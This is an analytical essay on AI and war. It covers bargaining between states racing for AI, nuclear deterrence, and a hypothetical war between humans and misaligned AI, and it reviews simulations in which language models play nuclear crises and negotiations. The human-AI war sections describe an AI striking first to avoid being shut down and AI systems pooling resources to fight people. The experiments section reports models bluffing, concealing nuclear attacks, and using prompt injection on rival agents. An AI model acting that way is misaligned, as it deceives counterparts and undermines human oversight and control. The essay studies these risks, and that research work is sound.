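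Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is less reassured. He argues in the same collection that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, along with the diplomacy and military contacts that helped them avoid war.

### Would the laggard believe it?

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can do. A government could start a war because it wrongly believes a rival is about to become unbeatable, but it has no reason to attack over a real shift in power that it hasn't noticed.

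According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. In that case, Mueller suggests, its leaders would put more effort into spying on American laboratories than into attacking them.

These beliefs could change quickly, and AI companies have a financial reason to encourage the more alarming ones. Claiming that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world may attract investors, but it also gives rival governments a reason to consider force. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential, though he admits governments have little control over what companies say.

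### How long would an attack delay the leader?

An attack that destroys most of a country's AI chips may gain the attacker little time. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects the total to double every year. An attack destroys 90 of them but leaves the supply of new chips intact.

| | Planned computing power | After the attack | Time behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year later | 200 | 110 | About 10 months |
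| Two years later | 400 | 310 | About 4 months |

The delay from destroying a country's AI chips shrinks because each year's new chips outnumber all the earlier ones. Destroying its chip factories as well would delay the country for longer. But its government could give the surviving chips to its best AI project, and bombing a data centre doesn't erase what researchers have learned. The damage is hardest to repair early on, but that is also when there is the least evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify a war.

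Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, threats and the assassination of researchers as alternatives to missiles. Small attacks are easier to deny, so the threat of retaliation is less likely to deter them, but they also tend to do less damage. The American AI industry is large and spread across many companies, so crippling it would take far more than a few such attacks.

AI facilities can also become targets in wars that have other causes. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States.

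*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that the great powers keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance through AI. Such threats work only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far, which is difficult when the most important progress is in software. And if an attack would delay the leader by only a few months, the leader might accept the damage and continue. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

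### What nuclear weapons change

Fearon doubts that AI could shift power between nuclear states enough to justify an attack. To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build an almost perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at nearly the same time, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. The rival could make this harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop bombs that were smuggled in.

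Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A country that became enormously rich through AI would also find it hard to invade a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could still refuse bad terms on vital matters after falling behind, so it has less to fear from waiting.

Nuclear deterrence has limits. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory less vital to a nuclear rival, and that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks efforts to protect nuclear forces from AI could create new dangers. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally can't rely on nuclear deterrence. Brundage warns that a government might strike first if it *believed* a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons.

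The table shows roughly how much the laggard's choice depends on these judgements. It gives the highest risk of nuclear war at which attacking would still seem better than waiting. It assumes the laggard thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader with a decisive advantage would use it to end the laggard's independence, and that this would be as bad as nuclear war.

| Chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage | If an attack is sure to prevent this | If an attack prevents it one time in three |
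|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.7% |

In the top row, the laggard has a 25% chance of losing its independence if it waits. An attack with a one-in-three chance of working lowers this to about 17%, so it is worthwhile only if the added risk of nuclear war is below 10%. At the commenter's estimate of the leader's chances, the laggard would accept a risk of less than 2%. The real limits are probably lower, because an attack has other downsides and could make a surviving leader more hostile.

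A large missile strike on a nuclear power would probably exceed most of these limits, but a cyberattack might not. This suggests that the AI race is more likely to result in covert sabotage than deliberate war, although sabotage could still escalate into war.

### Hopes of a quick victory

AI could also lead to war by making a government too confident. Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst, warns in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that countries often attack because they think a new technology will bring a fast and easy victory. AI may be especially tempting because it could seem to offer a quick way to eliminate an enemy's leaders.

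O'Hanlon's examples include Germany in 1914, whose railways and weapons industry encouraged it to think it could defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. In 1941 Hitler was so sure of German technology and fighting skill that he sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. American leaders expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and later expected precision weapons to make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy. The Iraqi government fell quickly, but the war continued.

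These cases show that technology can contribute to mutual optimism, but not how often it does, since O'Hanlon chose wars that went badly. AI may be more likely than the Ottoman cannons of 1453 to cause disagreement about who would win, because much of its military value would be in secret software that hasn't been used in a war. Both the attackers and the defenders in 1453 had heard about the cannons' success.

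AI could also make governments more cautious. Fearon points out that if both sides become better at hacking, neither can be sure that its own weapons and communications will work when it attacks. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

### Sharing benefits, inspecting data centres and agreeing on limits

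Sharing the benefits of AI addresses the commitment problem by making it less harmful to lose the race. But the laggard has to believe that the leader will keep sharing once nobody can force it to, so a promise of future wealth has the same weakness as a promise not to attack. Benefits that the laggard receives now, such as access to advanced models, are more convincing. Mueller adds that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behavior. However, sharing technology can also strengthen the laggard's military.

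Delaney suggests two ways to make the leading state's promises more believable. Better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to honour a treaty. Developers could also build a superintelligence that refused to help its own country disempower others, though rivals would need a way to check that it would refuse.

Inspection mainly reduces private information. In the RAND collection, Brundage argues that computing power is a good place to start, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could account for most of a country's chips and how it used them, leaving only a small amount of "dark compute". Special hardware might also confirm facts about an AI system without revealing everything else about it. But counting chips doesn't reveal how good the algorithms are, so two countries with equal computing power could have AI systems of very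 different ability.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They argue that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the AI, which could expose military and commercial secrets. Inspectors of nuclear power plants learn little about a country's other weapons, so governments find them easier to accept. Vaynman and Volpe want the leading countries and companies to agree to make military AI recognisable, for example through digital watermarks or separate hardware, rather than to limit AI itself. That would reduce uncertainty about weapons, but it wouldn't stop one side from pulling ahead.

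International limits on AI development could reduce the commitment problem by making the shift in power smaller or slower. Such limits would depend on inspections, because a government that suspects cheating has the same reason to strike first as one with no agreement. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Their agreement may lower the risk of a nuclear accident, but it does little to slow a shift in power.

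In 2026, researchers were still debating what kind of agreement to seek. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to model the race and found that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its developers intend, could give rivals a reason to cooperate to limit AI's spread. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests that sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and recommends building trust through small, practical steps. These are easier to agree on but may come too slowly if AI changes the balance of power within a few years.

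*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes measures that the United States could take without an agreement. The country would develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt, without trying to win the race or slow it. Better defences make it less dangerous to fall behind, and a more resilient industry gives rivals less to gain from attacking. But some of these measures could make an agreement harder to reach. For example, spreading chips across many protected sites makes them harder to destroy but also harder to inspect.

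## Would AI systems and humans settle or fight?

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, *AI and Society*, July 2025) is about a possible war between people and AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. Bargaining theory predicts that the two sides would settle if they agreed on their chances of winning and could trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both conditions are less likely to hold between people and AI systems than between human states.

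The argument covers only AI systems roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems couldn't threaten anyone, and much stronger ones would have little or no reason to bargain. Goldstein thinks this range is wide, but one reader of his online summary disagreed. If AI systems passed through the range within months, the argument would apply only for that long.

The AI systems wouldn't need a state of their own. Goldstein suggests they could pool money through cryptocurrencies, strike at companies that use AI workers and eventually pay for their own police. Even poorly coordinated systems could fight as guerrillas do in a civil war.

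### Why the two sides might expect different winners

An AI's military strength would be hard to measure. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. The fighting might be over computers and data rather than land, and biological weapons might have no effect on the AI side. AI systems also decide much faster than people and can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training.

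The weakest step in the argument is from uncertainty to disagreement. As Goldstein acknowledges, two sides that know very little might still agree on the odds. They can also disagree and still settle, especially if war would be very destructive. If war would do each side damage worth 30% of what is at stake, a deal is possible unless the chances of winning they give themselves add up to more than 160%.

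Goldstein gives two main reasons to expect serious disagreement. AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and people may be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI could be an independent agent, so they may assume it can't win. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and human leaders are certain of victory. The humans will insist on at least 90. That leaves at most 10 for the AI, so it will settle only if it puts its own chance of winning at 20% or less.

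Different methods don't have to produce different answers, though. The best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters, and two forecasters who are both usually right can't often disagree wildly. They could disagree much more about an unprecedented war. The argument from overconfidence holds even if only the humans are wrong, but it depends on leaders still dismissing AI once it is strong enough to fight them. By then they would have seen far more of what it can do.

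### When AI power rises in jumps

A deal that suits both sides today may not last if AI keeps getting stronger. Goldstein expects further gains because more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. People would then have a reason to shut the systems down while they still could, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

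Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argued that rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power. The danger therefore comes mainly from sudden jumps in power, and much of the evidence for those comes from test scores. The weakest step in this argument is inferring a jump in the chance of winning a war from a jump in a score. Suppose a task has ten steps and an AI's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 95%. Its chance of completing the whole task rises from 11% to 60%, although its underlying skill has improved much less. The AI's chance of success would jump in the same way if it were planning an attack in which ten things had to go right, but this might hardly matter in a war that depended mostly on factories and electricity.

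AI progress would also strengthen any systems that stayed under human control, so it wouldn't necessarily shift power away from people. Goldstein's argument holds only if hostile systems gain more than those under human control.

The essay *freeing thucydides* adds that faster change raises the stakes and so increases the pressure to negotiate, but it also makes promises harder to trust. That pressure helps only if the two sides can find a way to ensure that a deal is kept. Otherwise, a side that is about to fall behind has just as much reason to attack.

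Some concessions would themselves shift power, such as letting an AI improve itself or giving people an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in these cases, because whoever gives way will be weaker in the next negotiation. He compares them to a dispute over high ground that would give its owner a military advantage. But a small concession shifts power only slightly, which may be manageable for the reason Fearon gave. People could let an AI improve itself in limited steps and test it after each one. An off-switch is harder to divide, though it could cover only some data centres.

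### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein thinks a war between AI systems and humans could easily become total. Human enemies often observe limits, such as sparing civilians or stopping at a river, because each side can see the limit and expects the other to respect it. Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

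In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

This argument is about how destructive a war would be, not whether it would start. If both sides expect a total war, they have more to lose and should accept a wider range of settlements. People could also create focal points in advance. Goldstein mentions giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each city to a group of computers that people would destroy if that city were attacked.

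### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models, is more optimistic. He points out that economic models of war don't assume rivals share any values. They often assume each side cares only about itself, and still predict that the two sides will usually compromise because fighting is wasteful. In his view, an AI with strange goals would be in much the same position as a foreign company.

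Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, assuming that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. He also thinks it highly likely that people will at some point trade with AIs that have different values.

Barnett is right that different values aren't enough to cause a war, but hidden strength or broken promises may still cause one. Wei Dai, whose debate with Barnett partly inspired Goldstein's paper, gave the example of an AI that puts its chance of winning at 99% while people put theirs at 50%. No deal would satisfy both unless war would destroy about a third of the prize, cutting the AI's expected gain from fighting to roughly 66% of the prize and people's to 33%. Dai also asked how people could trust an AI to keep its word as it grew stronger. If people consumed much more than they produced, others would have little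 reason to protect them, a position Dai compared to that of landlords after a communist takeover.

Barnett replied that people already misjudge one another, yet most live in peace, so making one side more rational shouldn't make war more likely. He accepted that human irrationality could plausibly lead to a war with AI, but not that this was the default outcome. Dai answered that people have seen many human wars and so have some idea of how the next one might go, but they have no such experience with AI. That seems a good reason to expect larger errors, though it doesn't show that they would be large enough to prevent a deal.

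### Peace on bad terms

Even if Barnett is right that the two sides would settle, people might get very little, an objection that the blogger charlesd353 raised and discussed with Barnett. A settlement can't give people more than their chance of winning a war plus the damage the war would do to the AI, because beyond that point the AI would rather fight.

Suppose people have a 1% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war would cost the AI 2. The AI expects 99 − 2 = 97 from fighting, so it will concede at most 3.

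| People's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Most that people can get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% |

People might get less than the 3%. If losing meant extinction, they would accept almost anything, and an AI that could make a final offer would have no reason to be generous. The limit also falls as the AI becomes stronger. Unless something bound the AI to a deal that gave people 60%, it could later demand one that gave them 3%.

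Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI may not spare people even if it would give up very little by doing so. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people their share. But Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, wouldn't hand over $77, about the same fraction of his wealth, just because someone asked. In the bargaining model, the AI gives something up only if it would lose more by refusing.

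People could raise the limit by making war more destructive. If they could credibly threaten to destroy 20% of the prize, the limit in the example would rise from 3% to 21%. An automatic system that destroyed resources if the AI broke an agreement could also make the agreement easier to trust. However, an AI with copies of itself and factories in many places would have less to fear from such threats.

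Barnett replies that a small share could still be enough. He has suggested that people might be well off with even 0.01% of all resources, though this isn't his main estimate of what they would get. His argument depends on enormous growth. If total resources grew a hundredfold, 3% of them would be three times everything people have today. For 0.01% to match what people have today, the total would have to grow ten-thousandfold, which would take about 35 years at 30% a year.

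The difficulty is getting through those years. Housing everyone at the density of Bangladesh would take about 4% of the world's land, but farming now uses 44% of habitable land. During a period of rapid growth, an AI would also give up more by leaving those resources to people, because it could invest them. A small share might eventually make people rich, but they would first have to survive on it, and the AI would have to keep the deal while it grew stronger.

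*Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes an extreme case in which an AI offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe. Accepting would be far better than a nearly hopeless fight, but developers would already have failed badly if people had to consider the offer. So a high chance of a settlement is a weak argument for building misaligned AI sooner, though a better one for preparing to negotiate if someone builds it anyway.

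### Legal rights that make cooperation pay

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems some legal rights so that both they and humans gain more from peace. In the paper's model, people and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. People could do this by shutting the AI down or retraining it.

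| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

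Salib and Goldstein argue that the more obvious legal remedies wouldn't work. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expected people to shut it down. A right not to be switched off would be worth little if the AI didn't believe people would respect it. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to fight, because a side that broke it and won could destroy the courts.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* suggests instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts could enforce agreements of this size, and each one would leave both sides better off. In the paper's model, every trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. When Barnett shared the paper in 2024, he wrote that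 it matched many of his own thoughts.

Trade doesn't remove the danger entirely, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. Suppose each side expects the other either to attack immediately or to trade peacefully throughout.

| Expected number of trades | Value of trading | Trading is better if the risk of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
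| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

At 1,667 trades, even a slight fear of attack would make it better to strike first. The proposal therefore works only if trade is worth much more than an attack.

It also depends on trade continuing. An attacker would presumably keep what it had already earned, so at any moment each side is choosing between attacking and the trades still to come. If both sides knew that fewer than 1,667 trades remained, attacking would again yield more. A side that saw this point approaching would have a reason to attack before the other did.

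Trade could lose its value if people had little left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this will take longer than many expect, partly because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to people and concentrating on what it does best. But charlesd353 objects in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* that this principle determines who should do which task, not how much they will earn. Horses lost their work after the car was invented, and Europe has about 90% fewer of them than in 1890. If AI workers became cheap enough, human wages could fall close to zero.

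People would still own land and computers that an AI wanted, but the AI could seize those in an attack. It would lose the labour of anyone it killed, so human labour gives it a stronger reason to keep the peace than human property does.

### More than two players

Salib and Goldstein say that some of their results depend on the payoffs they chose. They used a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest problem of its kind to solve. If AI systems already ran much of the economy, an attack by either side could destroy a lot of what it hoped to gain. If this cut the reward for a surprise attack from 5,000 to 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, even without new legal rights, though each might still attack out of fear.

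A bigger simplification is the model's use of only two players. People belong to rival companies and states, and AI systems may have different goals from one another. Another reader of Goldstein's summary made this objection to the war paper. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only that one AI, or several acting together, become strong enough to compete with human states.

That is a reasonable defence of the claim that a war could happen, but it gives less support to the proposal for legal rights. A war may start if even one dangerous AI doesn't prefer trade. If 100 AI systems each had an independent 1% chance of attacking in a given year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one attack that year. One company could also shut down an AI whose rights everyone else respected, and other AIs might conclude that human promises were worthless. But having many parties can also help,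 since AIs that profit from trade would have a reason to stop one that threatened it.

It may not be clear who is making the promise. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal with one copy of a model might not bind the others. AI systems also have reason to doubt human offers, because researchers often deceive them in safety tests. Researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic made a real offer to Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. It could object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases direct up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But the payment changed its behaviour no more than a chance to take its objections to the Anthropic employee responsible for model welfare did. The model responded to an offer in that experiment, but there was no sign that it accepted because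 of the money.

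## How do today's AI models behave in negotiations and simulated crises?

The offer to Claude 3 Opus involved real money, but most experiments on how AI models handle conflict are games. In 2024, researchers had five language models run countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. The models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All of them were prone to sudden escalation, according to a summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

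### Nuclear crises between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a longer and more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move and announced its own. Both sides then secretly and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game mainly tests how models handle hidden information, because neither side can see what the other intends and announcements are not binding.

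In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons or took a step that Payne ranks higher, such as threatening to destroy cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents turned a less extreme choice into a full attack. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Returning forces to their starting positions was the mildest action any model took, and it made up 7% of choices.

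| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did roughly what it had announced | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Went further than it had announced | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Did less than it had announced | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The models bluffed and concealed attacks. Claude usually kept its word when little was at stake, but most of its nuclear moves went further than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and made threats that it didn't carry out. Gemini took this as a sign that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons, and GPT-5.2 then launched several nuclear strikes. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

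The game's rules probably explain part of this behavior. One side's gain in territory was the other's loss, the more aggressive action usually gained territory, and the damage to each army mattered only for later fighting. The game therefore had almost no bargaining range, so a model that refused to concede wasn't passing up a deal that would have suited both sides. In games with a deadline, whoever held more territory at the end won, so attacking on the last turn was a good move because the opponent couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2's sudden aggression under a deadline fits that incentive, though it also shows that a model that is restrained in one test can be dangerous in another.

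The instructions also encouraged aggression. One scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, the models always argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, which looks like the logic of preventive war. But the rising power's prompt said that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same game, so the results can't show that the models were more aggressive than human players would have been.

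### How much depends on the wording

Models look less aggressive when they only give advice. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises. They varied the country and the wording, and gave each prompt to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 1.9% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers.

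These results are closer to Payne's than they seem. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 8% chance of being a nuclear threat or attack, about 92% of games would include at least one. A model that seems cautious in a single answer could still be dangerous in a long crisis.

The models' answers also varied widely. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended these options more often when told that the country's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning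 in Japanese than in English.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found similar effects in 3,604 games about Greenland, in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. All eight models escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts in English that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its normal level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of games, but the rest can't all be counted as failed bargaining, since leaving Greenland with Denmark would also be peaceful.

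These studies also have problems that better prompts wouldn't solve. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model told to play a national leader may reasonably treat the task as a game to win. The models also learned from human writing about crises. Payne points out that this writing includes Cold War texts that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable. A model may therefore be imitating strategists' arguments, and such imitation is weak evidence about what an AI would do to protect its own goals.

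### Winning a larger share or reaching a deal

Negotiations over prices and contracts are a better test of bargaining, because both sides can gain from a deal. The largest experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), was a competition in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer, or the price of a table or chair. These negotiations also test bargaining with hidden information, since an agent doesn't know what its opponent would accept.

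An AI model rated each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness in pressing one's own interests. Warm agents reached more deals and did better overall, though they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made but more often failed to reach a deal.

A negotiating style that is best for one agent can therefore be worse for the two together. Suppose a tough agent gets 65 of every 100 at stake and reaches a deal 80% of the time, while a friendly one gets 50 and reaches a deal 90% of the time. The tough agent earns 52 on average and the friendly one 45, but the tough agent's negotiations waste twice as much of the joint gain. A failed sale usually leaves both sides with nothing gained, but failed talks in a military crisis can leave both much worse off, so a style that earns more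 in a market could be disastrous in a crisis.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and specially built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive offers, even though other players often rejected those offers. The language models made more conservative offers and, as a group, captured about as much of the available gains as the people did.

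The two skills don't always conflict. One of the most successful agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition worked out both sides' likely priorities beforehand and hid this reasoning from its opponents. It earned the most points in negotiations over several issues, where each side could give way on what it cared about less. It also ranked near the top for total value created and opponents' satisfaction. Another agent used prompt injection, a trick that got rival AIs to reveal what they would accept. It won large shares but ranked in the bottom 12% for opponents' satisfaction. Prompt injection removes private information to the disadvantage of the side that loses it, and gives other agents a reason to guard their secrets more closely.

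Warmth itself may not have produced the deals, because participants wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warmer ones may also have been better at designing agents. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so an agent faced no later consequences for exploiting the other side.

A high rate of agreement isn't always good. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. The deal was outside the bargaining range, because the user would have preferred no deal.

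An agent's success also depends on how many alternatives the other side has. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a freight tournament in which agents for shippers and carriers negotiated prices before a separate system paired them up. One carrier agent, trained by trial and error, beat all eight of its rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it found a partner in 16% of cases, down from 62%. Some of that drop was unavoidable because there were fewer shippers to pair with. But an agent's good record against opponents with few alternatives is weak evidence of how it will do against opponents with many.

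### Agents that can bind themselves

Other experiments study the problem of broken promises by letting agents make enforceable agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In its version of the dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When the models played the games once, with no way to bind themselves, all consistently defected, as any rational selfish player would.

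Tewolde and colleagues then tried four remedies: repeating the game, showing players each other's past behavior, letting them hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best. For example, a contract might require a player who defects alone to pay the other player 2 points, so that defecting alone yields only 1 point while cooperating yields 2. Repeating the game worked much less well when the models kept changing partners. They also simulated a population in which the most successful models spread, and cooperation became more common with these remedies in place.

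In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had models write their own agreements. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 small boards. A player crosses the board by giving up a chip of the right colour for each square, and often needs chips that only its partner has. It scores 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for each chip it has left.

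Suppose the red player can take the shortest route without trading and score 70, while the blue player is one red chip short and would score nothing. If blue swaps two of its chips for one of red's, red scores 75 and blue 65, which doubles the total from 70 to 140. The models did poorly on unequal boards like this, where one side didn't need a deal.

In one version of the game, players could only promise to pay for a partner's later move, and they could break that promise. In others, they first negotiated a contract that the game enforced. Some contracts were computer-readable lists of payments, while others stayed in ordinary language and another AI model interpreted the conversation to determine what the players had agreed to. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

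*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* used agents that are simpler than language models and learn by trial and error. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit. The proposed actions are binding only if every agent commits. These agents received more reward than several alternatives, including agents that learned independently and agents that could give one another rewards for cooperating.

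In all three studies, the experimenters supplied enforcement that the players couldn't escape. Rival states lack such enforcement, so the results show that AI agents can use a reliable enforcer, but not that they could create one. The studies also provide little evidence about incompatible commitments. The contracts and joint plans take effect only when the players agree to them, which prevents two binding demands from clashing. Payne's game comes closer to testing such commitments, because both sides choose at the same time and each may escalate in the hope that the other will back down. But a model can change course on the next turn, so it never irrevocably commits to a demand.

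### Do more capable models reach agreement more often?

There is no good evidence that more capable models cooperate more. Tewolde and colleagues found that both large and small models defected in one-off games, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. They also cite studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Enforcement made far more difference than the choice of model, and capable models recognised that it had made cooperating in their own interest.

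Greater ability more clearly helps an agent win a larger share of a deal than it helps the two sides reach one. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. *PieArena* (2026), which tests language models on negotiation cases from business schools, notes that the task gets harder as the opponent gets stronger. If both sides improve, they may become harder to exploit without reaching more deals.

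Payne's results also provide no evidence that judging an opponent better leads to restraint. Claude Sonnet 4 forecast its opponents' moves more accurately than the other two models, yet it threatened all-out nuclear attack in 64% of its games, the highest share of the three. When it played against a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. That was only one game, and its rules rewarded escalation. By contrast, in an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025, OpenAI's models kept cooperating with opponents that exploited them. Developers have since released newer models, which may not behave in either of these ways.

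## How far can past wars be used to estimate conflict between AI systems?

Any numerical estimate of conflict between AI systems has to start with past conflicts between people, because games between language models can't show how often future AI systems would fight over something they really wanted. One way is to multiply the number of serious disputes by the chance that a dispute turns violent and by the average share of value that a violent dispute destroys.

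Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems have 50 serious disputes in a century, 4% of them turn violent, and each violent one destroys 2% of everything of value. The expected loss is 50 × 0.04 × 0.02, or 4%. If each of the three inputs is really a third as large, the loss is only about 0.15%. If each is three times as large, the formula gives 108%, which is impossible. If each of the resulting 18 violent conflicts instead destroys 6% of what remains, the total loss is about 67%. So fairly modest errors in the inputs can change the estimate from a minor loss to a catastrophe.

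Forecasters already use shorter versions of this method. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. Multiplying these gives the 0.1% listed for him in Michael Aird's 2020 database of risk estimates. One comment in a forecast by the group Samotsvety (2024) puts the chance of a conflict over Taiwan at 15% and the chance that such a conflict would kill a million people at 40%, for a combined chance of 6%.

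### What the historical record can supply

Past wars are most useful for estimating the chance that a dispute turns violent. About 1 in 26 militarized disputes between states has become a war, and the reasons for settling don't depend on the parties being human. But an estimate for AI systems would need a comparable definition of a dispute. If seizing a fishing boat counts as a dispute between states, a blocked cyberattack should probably count as one between AI systems, and there could be millions of such attacks.

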